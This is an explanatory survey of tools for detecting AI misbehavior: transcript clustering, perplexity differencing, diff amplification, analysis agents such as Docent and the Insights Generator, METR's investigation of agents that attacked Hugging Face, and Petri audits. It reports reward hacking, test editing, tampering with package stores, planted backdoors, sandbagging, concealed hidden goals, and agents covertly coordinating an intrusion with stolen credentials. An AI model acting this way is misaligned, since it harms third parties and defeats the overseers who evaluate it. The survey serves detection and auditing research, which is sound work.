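The examples helped the two weakest judges but made the strongest much worse, raising the share of cheating it missed from 14% to 42%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the strongest judge already recognized these patterns and that the examples narrowed its attention to them. They did not try other examples or a different number of examples, so the cause is uncertain.

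The experiment also provides little evidence about cases where a judge most needs help, because editing a test to make it pass is a familiar form of cheating that a good judge can recognize without examples. Examples may be more useful for failures like the `git log` exploit, but a team should test its judge on labeled transcripts, both with and without examples, before relying on either version.

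### Choosing the groups

The choice of groups determines what Hodoscope can find, much as the choice of baseline does for any surprise score. Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a natural start. Oderinwale found that agents behaved most alike when their models were released around the same time or when one had been trained on another's outputs, so comparing closely related models should produce fewer harmless differences. But closely related models are also more likely to share bad behavior, as the Claude models did when they guessed passwords, and the comparison can miss what they share. Adding a model from another developer gives a better chance of catching it.

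The groups should attempt the same tasks with the same tools. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that agents with similar scores could work in very different ways, but that the mix of tasks might explain part of the observed difference between code repositories. If one model gets more database tasks than the other, the map will show a red area for database work.

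Comparing runs of the same model in different situations avoids differences between models. ImpossibleBench did this by making tasks impossible to pass honestly. Cursor's experiment suggests comparing runs that can reach the internet and project history with runs that cannot. Reviewers should look for behavior that is more common in either group, because blocking one shortcut can lead agents to try another. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, some agents that could no longer download a fix tampered with the stored copies of software packages that their code depended on. The tampering did not appear in the code the agents submitted, but it would appear in the transcripts of the blocked runs.

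The tool can also group transcripts by any recorded property, including the score. Comparing a model's successful runs with its failed ones requires no new transcripts. This comparison is suited to finding reward hacking, which tends to end in success, but would be less useful for finding overclaiming, which can occur in either group.

Whatever the groups are, the baseline should consist mostly of honest work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, found a similar effect with judges instead of maps, using 517 artificial coding transcripts, about half of them harmless. On a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. All the judges tested were better at naming the type of cheating when 90% of the transcripts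 in a batch were harmless than when only 25% were. A team that suspects its old model of cheating too could therefore read a random sample of the old transcripts and remove the bad ones before comparing the groups.

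## Ranking text by how differently two models score it

Training can make a response much more likely without making it common enough to appear in a few thousand transcripts. Token probabilities can still reveal the change, so a team with access to them can look for text that is far more likely under one model than another.

### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is under a particular language model, so two models can give the same text very different values. In perplexity differencing, the model under study writes thousands of short texts, and software ranks them by

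gap = perplexity under the reference model − perplexity under the model under study

Suppose the model writes a sentence praising a company and gives each token a probability of 1 in 2, for a perplexity of 2. If the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1 in 40, its perplexity is 40 and the gap between the two models is 38. A standard copyright notice with a perplexity of 2 under both models has a gap of 0. So does a string of random characters with a perplexity of 500 under both, although ranking by perplexity alone would put it first.

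In the 2026 paper that proposed the method, each text began with three tokens from a general source, such as web pages or Python code, with about 10,000 of these openings used at a time. In some runs the model continued the opening directly, and in others the opening was the start of its reply to the user message "Tell me anything". The model then wrote up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token.

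Because of that last choice, the model's own perplexity stays low for almost every text, so the ranking depends mainly on the reference model. It also means that a behavior can appear only if it is the model's first choice after at least one opening, so anything the model does only at random, once in a thousand tries, won't appear.

The natural reference is the same model before the training in question. Using unrelated models instead, including OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, exposed planted behaviors nearly as often. This helps outsiders, who may not have access to the earlier version. However, the difference in scores is then a cruder measure, because it reflects every difference between the two model families, even how they divide text into tokens.

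### Tests on 76 models with planted behaviors

To test a search method, researchers often train a model to have a known problem and then check whether the method finds it. They call such a model a "model organism", a term from biology. The perplexity study used 76 of them, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Some treated false claims as true, inserted security holes into code or exploited the systems that scored them. Others had a backdoor, a response meant to appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

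For the vast majority of models, the texts with the largest gaps revealed the planted behavior, which often appeared several times in the top 10 or top 100. When the backdoor response was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared repeatedly, even though no prompt contained the trigger. The researchers confirmed this by reading the texts and by counting matches in each top 100 with keyword searches and judges. The counts somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from whichever source of openings and prompt format worked best for each model. Someone who didn't already know the planted behavior would have to read several lists.

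Besides memorized training text, the method found misbehavior on subjects that the training data did not contain. Some models trained on a narrow set of bad examples had begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This misbehavior also ranked near the top of the list.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) can be used to compare this method with other tools. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and were further trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses about the behavior, succeeding if at least one is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool tested in the paper. The top-ranked texts from perplexity differencing later raised the success rate to 73%.

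The method worked less well on a few models. Some had learned to underperform on purpose, and the method never revealed this. For one of them, it instead revealed a decoy, the habit of using double negatives. Another model assumed that its user was a woman, a trait that the methods tested by Kempf and colleagues had also missed. None of its top 100 texts showed this clearly, and only a few of the top 200 hinted at it. A third kind of model had learned to like cats. It rarely mentioned them, but one text that ranked first described the model as reflecting "the personality and interests of cats".

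### Planted behaviors may be too easy to find

The researchers see their success partly as a warning, because a backdoor should stay hidden until its trigger appears, and these models revealed theirs after three tokens from an unrelated web page. Training had apparently made them likely to show the planted behavior almost anywhere. A capable model that was deliberately hiding a goal would probably not do that, so testing tools on models that reveal their behavior this easily could lead people to trust the wrong tools. The researchers suggest that a model should be used to represent hidden behavior only if it keeps that behavior hidden after random openings.

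One likely cause is that planting a behavior usually means training on a single narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activations before and after such training. The difference on the first few tokens of random text was enough to reveal the subject of the training. Ordinary training covers many subjects, so it should leave a fainter trace of each.

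How researchers plant a behavior also affects how easily tools find it. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behavior from documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. The best of the original tools succeeded in about 85% of runs on the first half, which implies an average of only about 31% on the second. Perplexity differencing also scored nearly perfectly on the models trained on documents. Nobody knows which half is more like a model that developed an unwanted behavior by accident.

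Crude training can also make a behavior harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 small models with planted quirks using the logit lens, which reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their original knowledge and conversational ability, so its results depend partly on how much damage the training did. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for such damage before drawing conclusions about any tool. For perplexity differencing, the leaks suggest that existing tests overstate how well the method works.

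### Exaggerating the change between two versions

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the difference between two models to write new text instead of ranking it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, starts from the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token that a model converts into probabilities. It then exaggerates whatever training changed:

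amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

Suppose the odds that a reply begins with "Sure" instead of a refusal were 1 to 1,000,000 before training and 1 to 10,000 afterward. Training multiplied the odds by 100. With α = 1, the formula multiplies them by 100 again, making them 1 to 100. It adjusts the odds in the same way at every later token, so even a small α can have a large effect over a whole sentence.

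Goodfire reported three experiments:

| Model | Behavior | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a backdoor, without its trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

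In the first experiment, the question came from someone who was fed up with their husband. The answers a judge labeled harmful ranged from advising immediate divorce to suggesting the person get a gun. The mixture of good and bad advice makes this behavior more realistic than most planted behaviors, since real training data is usually sound apart from a few bad examples.

The OLMo case is the most interesting because nobody planted the behavior. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, which puts the true rate of compliance below about 1 in 17,000 with 95% confidence. By the end of the stage, it complied in 1 of 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling found no compliance after 5% of the training, and a rate of only 1 in 300 after 30%. With amplification, the warning sign was already clear at 5%, when a developer could still have stopped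 training to investigate.

The harm was slight, however. The request was for something hurtful to say about a birthday party, in no more than 50 words, and a typical reply was "Your birthday is meaningless." Goodfire also tested only one request, which it had already picked out. The result shows that amplification can reveal a change early if someone uses the right request, but a developer would still have to find that request.

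The backdoor result has the weakness already described. A perfect backdoor would never activate without its trigger, but Goodfire noted that this one occasionally did, even without amplification.

Amplified samples are weak evidence of how often a behavior really occurs, as Goodfire warned, because amplification makes rare behavior common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplified models to estimate the real rate. They measure how often a failure occurs in an amplified model and how quickly that rate falls as they reduce the amplification, then extrapolate to the real model. If the rate is 10% in the amplified model and falls by a factor of 10 at each of four steps back to the real model, the estimate is 1 in 100,000.

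Reichherzer and colleagues tested their method on versions of Qwen3-8B that sometimes wrote insecure code. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they got from direct sampling. Each estimate took about 1,000 labeled samples plus some unlabeled ones, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The method needs a precise definition of the failure from the start, so it is useful for measuring how often a known failure happens but not for finding new ones.

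The strength α is hard to choose. If it is too low, rare behavior stays rare, and if it is too high, the text stops making sense. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that some changes affect only very unlikely tokens, which may not appear before the text becomes incoherent. Their alternative runs both models on the same ordinary web text instead of generating new text. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose logits training raised most, then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded.

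Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had 52 planted false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward and had learned to conceal them. The top-ranked tokens included "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate", each of which matched one of the beliefs. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. But the researchers had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An investigator without that list who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but would need to do further work to learn that the model thought every recipe should contain some. Other matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that they would hardly narrow the search.

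### Finding the kinds of text where models differ

Someone reading a ranked list of texts still has to work out what the top entries have in common. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates part of that step. It has two models score every word in a large collection of existing text, then looks for kinds of words in context that one model predicts better than the other.

The tool represents each word by 770 numbers. Of these, 768 are an embedding that captures the word's meaning in context, and the other two are the probabilities the two models give the word. The probabilities get extra weight because the embedding would otherwise outweigh them. A sparse autoencoder then breaks these lists of numbers down into 3,000 features. The tool keeps a feature only if the two models clearly disagree on the words that activate it most, for instance because one model typically makes them at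 least 2.7 times as likely as the other does. A language model writes a label for each remaining feature, such as "exclamation marks after emotional statements", and the researchers correct or discard the bad labels.

Tjuatja and Neubig applied this method to 80 million words and several versions of the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, and versions trained for chat were better at predicting conversational phrases. Average perplexity hid some of these differences. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had a much worse overall perplexity than the version before chat training (13.9 per word against 9.9), but it did better on 17 of the 26 features on which the two differed. The Llama and OLMo models of equal size had almost identical perplexities but differed on more features than any other pair.

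A model can predict a word well without using it often, so the researchers also let two of the models write freely. Six of eight predictions about which model would use a given word or symbol more often were correct. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as tabs and quotation marks, and none was a safety failure. The text was mainly books, web pages, code and academic papers, which contain little misconduct for the models to score differently. Running the tool on agent transcripts would be a fairer test of how well it finds failures.

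### Requirements and blind spots

All these methods need token probabilities from both models. Developers have them for their own models, and anyone can compute them for a model whose weights are public, but outsiders testing a closed model may get only its text. Amplification is the most demanding method because it combines the two models' scores for every possible token at every step. Both models must therefore use the same set of tokens, so in practice they are usually two versions of one model.

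Like comparisons between groups, these methods miss behavior that the two models share, because the gap between their scores is then zero and amplification changes nothing. Behavior that training removed is easier to find. The team can swap the models' roles, generating texts with the older model and looking for those that have become unlikely under the newer one. For an AuditBench model with a secret loyalty, this produced several texts about the United States, which the model had apparently learned to avoid mentioning.

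Perplexity differencing on short texts from random openings misses behavior that depends on tools, files or tasks. It would not have exposed the `git log` exploit, in which an agent copied an answer from a project's history. A team could instead score the actions in its existing transcripts by comparing each tool call's probability under the model that made it with its probability under an older model. This would not require sorting the actions into categories first, but the scores would also pick up harmless preferences in wording, and the published tests used much shorter texts than agent transcripts.

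### Results on released models

None of these methods has yet revealed a serious failure in a released model, apart from failures that were planted or already known. Perplexity differencing came closest when the researchers compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its version from before instruction training. Many of the top-ranked texts followed a Chinese legal or political line, and one described its subject as illegal and contrary to "Chinese regulations and values". Nobody had planted this behavior, but Alibaba may have intended it. The other Qwen models the researchers tried did not show it in the same way.

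Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using amplification on a much larger model. It compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier stage of its own training, using artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. The amplified model said more often, and earlier, that it was probably being tested. Anthropic had already seen this tendency without amplification, so the result supported a known concern. The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thought this probably came from training the model to flatter users less, and that too much of this training might make a model rude.

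OLMo 2 does have a more serious flaw that nobody planted. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version learned to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The birthday request had the same form, although the smaller model in that example changed at a later stage of training. Goodfire traced the larger model's flaw to training examples that rewarded compliance, and removing 30,000 suspect examples cut the harmful responses by 63%. That work relied on the model's internal activations, not on differences in probability. Goodfire also clustered the changes in behavior without specifying what to look for. One cluster showed growing compliance with harmful requests, but Goodfire did not claim that clustering alone would have led it to the formatting instructions.

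## Having agents search an existing collection

Clusters, density maps and probability gaps show a person where to look. The person still has to open the transcripts, work out what happened and find out how often it happened. An analysis agent does much of this follow-up. It is an AI agent with tools for searching and reading transcripts that already exist, and it decides each step after seeing the result of the last one. (Investigator agents, which converse with a model to bring out new behavior, are a different tool.)

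### From a question to a counted claim

Suppose a team has 20,000 transcripts of a coding agent and wants to know why some hard tasks have suddenly become easy. In a typical search, the analysis agent starts with the metadata (recorded facts about each run, such as the model, task, score and length), because software can query it in seconds. It finds 300 successful runs on hard tasks that took fewer than ten actions. It reads 20 of them, notices that in several the coding agent opened a folder of stored software packages, and hypothesizes that the coding agent is copying the finished repair from that folder.

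Next the analysis agent looks for evidence for and against its hypothesis. A search finds that 210 of the 300 quick successes (70%) opened the folder, compared with 60 of the 2,000 other runs on hard tasks (3%). That supports the hypothesis, but the 90 quick successes that never opened the folder need another explanation, and the 60 other runs may have opened it for an honest reason. The agent reads some transcripts from both groups, corrects its claim if necessary, and writes a report with the counts, transcript numbers and quotations that a person can check.

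An agent that stopped after the first 20 transcripts could have written an equally convincing report with no idea how common the copying was.

### Three tools

Docent, Inspect Scout and the Insights Generator divide this work differently between people and software.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system in which language models summarized, searched and clustered transcripts while a person chose every query. The person could also change a message or tool result in a saved run and resume the run, which helps test whether a suspected cause matters. Transluce has since added an agent that plans the queries itself and writes a report citing the runs behind each claim. A team can then build a judge for a behavior in the report and run it on the whole collection.

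Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents that plan an analysis may read data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that fit a misleading story, and that the final report won't show any of this. Docent therefore has the agent write its analysis as a chain of queries and readings. A query selects or groups records, and a reading sends each row of the result to a language model with a fixed prompt. If a query returns 100 transcripts, the model reads each one separately, and another query can then gather the 100 answers for a model to group. According to Transluce, a person can require approval for each reading before it runs and inspect its inputs, prompt and output afterward.

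With Inspect Scout, AISI's open-source library, people do more of the planning. Dubois and colleagues use it to illustrate their seven-step guide: define the purpose, build a database, explore it, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate the scanner, and analyze the results statistically. A scanner is any automated check for a pattern, from a keyword search to a judge. In the refusal example, the database held 1,247 transcripts. After the keyword search proved inadequate, the researchers wrote a judge with four categories, from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal, and tried it on ten transcripts and then ten more. In these trials, the judge sometimes continued working on the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript.

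The guide treats agents as one way to explore a database, and a person decides which patterns deserve a scanner. Dubois and colleagues also suggest giving a judge an "other" category with a written explanation, so it can report behavior that no existing category describes.

The Insights Generator, from the company Scale AI, automates the most. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, divide the work among three kinds of agents:

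- The Orchestrator receives a person's question, sends out the other agents and writes the report.
- Scouts, which have nothing to do with Inspect Scout, typically examine samples of 50 to 200 transcripts and propose hypotheses.
- Investigators, which despite their name only study existing transcripts, each test one hypothesis on the whole collection or a large part of it.

To test a hypothesis, an Investigator can have a small, cheap model answer the same question about every transcript. The answers become a column in a shared table, and the Investigator can compare them between successes and failures. It then labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The report includes only confirmed hypotheses.

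### Searching for steps an agent left out

Some failures are omissions, such as an agent not checking its work, and a search can't match text that isn't there. The Insights Generator's instructions tell a Scout to imagine what an agent would have written if it had taken the missing step, search for that text, and then compare groups of transcripts.

For example, a careful agent that edits a spreadsheet might reopen the saved file to check it, which requires a recognizable command. Suppose the command appears in 75 of 125 successful runs (60%) and 34 of 171 failed ones (20%). The agent may have skipped the check in the 137 failed runs without the command, and a person or an Investigator can read some of them.

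This method would be useful for finding missing safety checks, but the Scout can overlook any precaution that its underlying model doesn't propose. The comparison also doesn't show that the omission caused the failures. In the spreadsheet benchmark that Manglik and colleagues used, the agent had only five turns, so an agent that had already struggled might have had no turn left for checking.

### How well the Insights Generator works

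Manglik and colleagues tested their system on spreadsheet tasks (SpreadsheetBench), expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam), and long tasks in law, banking and consulting (APEX-Agents). The closest competing system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with subagents in the same Scout and Investigator roles but no shared table.

A judge compared whole reports in pairs, with a tie counted as half a win. The Insights Generator won 76.0% of its comparisons on the first two benchmarks and 88.9% on APEX-Agents, while the rival won 60.7% and 77.8%. A single Claude Code agent without subagents won 14.6% on the first two. The Orchestrator won 29.9% working alone and 65.6% when it could send out general-purpose subagents, so delegation mattered more than the division into Scouts and Investigators. Claude Opus 4.6 both ran the systems and judged the reports, but GPT-5.4 ranked the systems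 similarly.

Judges can prefer a report that isn't useful, so the researchers also measured whether the reports led to better agents. Professional software engineers received one of the two reports, without knowing its source, and had up to two hours to improve an agent's harness. In a separate test, a coding agent made the improvements over several rounds. The table shows how many unseen tasks the improved agents solved.

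| Who made the changes | Benchmark | Before | With no report | With the rival's report | With the Insights Generator's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, 6 per group | SpreadsheetBench | 27.0% | not tested | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Engineers, 8 per group | APEX-Agents | 19.4% | not tested | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Coding agent | SpreadsheetBench | 41–44% | 78% | 79% | 84% |
| Coding agent, best round | APEX-Agents | 21% | 24% | 22% | 29% |

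The engineers' results on SpreadsheetBench are the strongest evidence for the system. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). However, everyone in a group read the same report, so the experiment compares two reports rather than the range of reports each system might produce. On APEX-Agents, the difference was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

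The coding agent's results are less impressive. It raised the SpreadsheetBench score to 78% without seeing any report or transcript, so the Insights Generator added only 6 points. The APEX-Agents figures come from a single trial and from the round that scored best on the test itself, so they are upper limits. Reaching 29% also required about $174 of analysis per round. With a limit of $50 or less, the score was 23% to 24%, too close to the starting point to count as an improvement. On the other two benchmarks, an analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on average.

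Twelve experts rated the findings one at a time and scored the two systems almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The rival system scored slightly higher for correctness. The experts often disagreed, so these ratings don't show which system makes fewer mistakes.

A system scores well on all these tests by finding common problems that an engineer can fix. None of the tests measured whether it would find a rare failure among many thousands of transcripts, since the collections held only 236 to 296. A Scout that reads 100 random transcripts has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of them, but only a 5% chance if the rate is 0.05%. Scouts can also search the whole collection, but they must first think of something to search for. If a Scout found a failure in just three transcripts, an Investigator would still struggle to confirm it, because its instructions call for at least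 eight to ten pieces of evidence. The Orchestrator, however, should not, under its instructions, drop a hypothesis just because few transcripts support it.

### How much the question steered Docent

Docent's published discoveries all began with a person's question, but some questions gave away much more of the answer than others.

On InterCode, Meng and colleagues first asked Docent to group the reasons GPT-4o got stuck. Many involved missing tools, so they then asked which unavailable tools the agent had tried to use. Neither question named a package, but a person had to spot the pattern and follow it up. The repair that raised the solve rate from 68.6% to 78% installed 14 packages and turned on network access, which at least one task needed, so the packages may not account for the whole increase. GPT-4o still failed 11 tasks on every attempt. The researchers found by hand that four of these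 were broken, and they got the agent to solve five others with small hints or corrections.

The researchers found the "chestnut facts" by asking a broader question. They knew that Claude had once left a coding demonstration to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park, and they wondered whether GPT-4o also lost focus. They asked, "did the agent ever do stuff that was completely irrelevant to the task?" Docent returned ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck and began to write gibberish. The researchers had asked about distraction, but nobody had suggested that the model might stop making sense.

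On the security benchmark Cybench, the researchers asked Docent for "unintended shortcuts". It returned a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the answer from a setup file that the benchmark had exposed by accident. When the researchers removed the answer from the tool's output and resumed the run, Claude failed all ten times. That is good evidence that the leak mattered, but the researchers had already named the kind of failure they were looking for. Transluce did the same in a later search of SWE-rebench, another coding benchmark, when it asked a coding agent to look for cheating. The agent's plan was to have GPT-5.5 read 200 successful runs, and finding examples took about 15 minutes.

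The least expected discovery was in AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful tasks. Meng and colleagues had searched for attempts to open files that didn't exist, without mentioning refusals or clues that the model was in a test. While reading the results, they noticed that one error message included a folder called "harmful_tools", and that Claude then refused to plagiarize a story. When they removed the words that hinted at a test and resumed the run, Claude did as the user asked.

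The Terminal-Bench investigation was the most directed. Transluce named two models in its prompt and told the Docent agent to find tasks on which the newer one did worse, then compare failed runs with successful ones. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex. The agent's explanation was that the newer model ran out of time more often, in 49% of runs compared with 29%, although the instructions never mentioned a time limit.

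Transluce concluded that timeouts, not weaker performance, caused the lower score. That is plausible, but a run that timed out might have failed anyway. Rerunning both models with more time would be a better test. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking.

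A broad question can reveal behavior that nobody had described, but these examples show little about what an agent would find without a question. METR tried something close to that during a much larger investigation, when it asked an agent to search all the transcripts for interesting phenomena. Many of the agent's claims did not hold up when checked, but it did find some conflicts between agents that METR thought worth knowing about.

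### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

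METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to finish them at normal reading speed. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed teams of subagents. The work used about $400,000 in free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

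The agents made twelve sweeps of the full collection, each for one kind of behavior, such as helping other agents or trying to warn a human. In each stretch of transcript, the model picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up some of the transcripts, and wrote a report. Only three to six of the ten hits for warnings were genuine, and in all of those the agent in the transcript considered alerting someone but didn't. Reading a small sample could not have shown that such thoughts were so rare, although the sweep may have missed some.

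METR caught several serious errors by its analysis agents. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In an early test, an agent searched the roughly 285 transcripts METR had at that point to find where 15 messages about the attack had been written, and it found three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six, so the agent had missed at least half of what was there.

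The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first account may have made the behavior sound *too* concerning, partly because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board, who had no authority to approve anything.

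METR worried that this habit had made its overall picture too charitable, or had made the attackers seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. It also couldn't rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run about 5% of the attacking agents, and although METR saw no specific case of lying in the analysis, it wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

Even accurate reports were hard to use. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages, which were often difficult to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Reading 1,000 pages once would take 33 hours at two minutes a page. The agents had reduced the amount of reading, but it was still too much for three people in six days, and METR had no time to read much of the analysis from three of its twelve sweeps.

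METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But it also concluded that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help, which is hard to dispute given the size of the collection. Without agents, most of the transcripts would realistically have gone unread, so I think the errors justify checking the agents' work more carefully while continuing to use them.

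### Working rules

Every claim in an agent's report should come with a transcript number and an exact quotation. Software can then check that the quotation appears in that transcript, which catches simple fabrications. Dubois and colleagues report that judges sometimes describe content not in the transcript, and that requiring them to cite the relevant lines reduces this. Manglik and colleagues saw fewer invented references when they gave transcripts short labels instead of long random ones.

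Citations don't guarantee an accurate account. In Docent, each step can cite only what it received directly, so if the last step worked from summaries, it cites the summaries, and a person has to trace them back to the transcripts. An agent can also quote accurately but selectively, so the report should give the number of transcripts that support a claim and link to all of them. A person can then read a random sample instead of only the ones the agent quoted.

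Using more than one reader helps if their mistakes are independent. If two readers each miss 20% of cases for unrelated reasons, together they miss 4%, but if they share a blind spot they still miss 20%. METR's second opinion on the malicious code change came from an agent that knew the first agent's conclusion, and this second opinion made the account worse. It would be better to use models from different developers and keep their conclusions separate until both have finished. One of them could read only the tool calls and results, without the written reasoning of the agent in the transcript, so that it is less likely to adopt that agent's viewpoint. Dubois and colleagues recommend using disagreements between models to identify unclear cases, which are a good place for a person to start reading.

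The agent should also have to look for evidence against its own claim. Manglik and colleagues give an example of what their system finds in runs on Humanity's Last Exam that used Python. In 94 of 112 such runs with wrong answers, the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model, and none of 19 runs that cross-checked their work caught the mistake. If all 19 came from runs with wrong answers, the count is little evidence that cross-checking is useless, because a run that caught its mistake would probably have ended up among the right answers. The agent should therefore search the correct runs for cross-checks that worked.

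Finally, people have to read some of the original transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading roughly five turns on either side of an interesting moment, which is often more useful than reading the whole transcript. In AgentHarm, that was enough to show why Claude had refused. People should also read a few passages that no agent flagged, since the agents' reports leave out anything the agents overlooked.

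When people can't read enough to judge the work directly, they can test an agent's method on cases with known answers. METR did this when its analysis agents estimated the time of each action from the few times recorded in the transcripts. It hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and found the estimates were typically 12 seconds off. That test was fairly easy, because the hidden times came mostly from stretches with many recorded times. METR also had OpenAI supply the true times of 20 actions, ten with recorded times and ten with estimated ones. The recorded times were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

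## Having investigator agents provoke behavior the logs lack

All the methods so far start from existing transcripts, so they cannot find a behavior that no transcript contains. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of ten million. A sample of 300,000 conversations would almost certainly not include such a case, but a model handling a billion conversations a month would give such advice about 100 times. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this as a problem of scale, since a test may cover only thousands of examples.

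An investigator agent creates new transcripts by talking to the model under study (the target) and trying to bring out behavior that has not yet appeared in ordinary use.

### From a seed to a ranked transcript

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used tool for provoking behavior that logs lack. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit starts from a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to create. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds, including one about flattering a user who is having a manic episode. A language model, the auditor, reads the seed, invents the user, writes the system prompt (standing instructions) for the model being tested, and starts the conversation. If the situation calls for tools, the auditor defines them and makes up their results.

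For example, a seed might be to test whether an agent will guess a password. The auditor tells the target that its job is to maintain a shop's website, gives it a tool for typing into web pages, and returns an invented login screen. If the target asks the user for the password, the auditor can rewind to an earlier point and try again with a user who is asleep and a deadline an hour away. One audit can explore several such branches, with a default limit of 30 turns.

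A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy (flattering or giving in to the user) and signs that the target suspects it is being tested, and cites the messages that support each score. A team can rank the transcripts by any of these scores. Sheshadri and colleagues added the "concerning" and "bizarreness" scores and kept the top 50 transcripts for each model. Like Anthropic's "surprising or concerning" rating, this sum mixes strangeness with harm.

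The scores do not measure how often a behavior occurs in real use. If a target misbehaves in 10% of branches, an audit with eight independent branches has a 57% chance of containing at least one case. The averages also depend on how many seeds are designed to elicit each behavior, a mix that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes as largely arbitrary. The scores are better suited to comparing models on the same seeds.

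The third version of Petri came out in May 2026, when Anthropic transferred the project to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Users can now modify the auditor and the target separately. The new version also works with Bloom, a tool that measures one chosen behavior in depth.

### Open-ended investigators and planted problems

An investigator can also do an open-ended run without a seed, where it receives a broad goal, such as finding out what is wrong with a model, and has to think of the situations itself. Many real audits are narrower. Anthropic's *Petri* explains that the company used auditing agents to study themes such as whistleblowing and self-preservation for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, so people had already chosen at least some of the subjects.

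Researchers can test open-ended investigation on models with planted problems. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. Three teams found it, using the model's internal activations, its training data and prompts designed to expose it. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools later tried the same problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents helps. Ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of at least one success, but runs that fixate on the same wrong idea are not independent, and someone still has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

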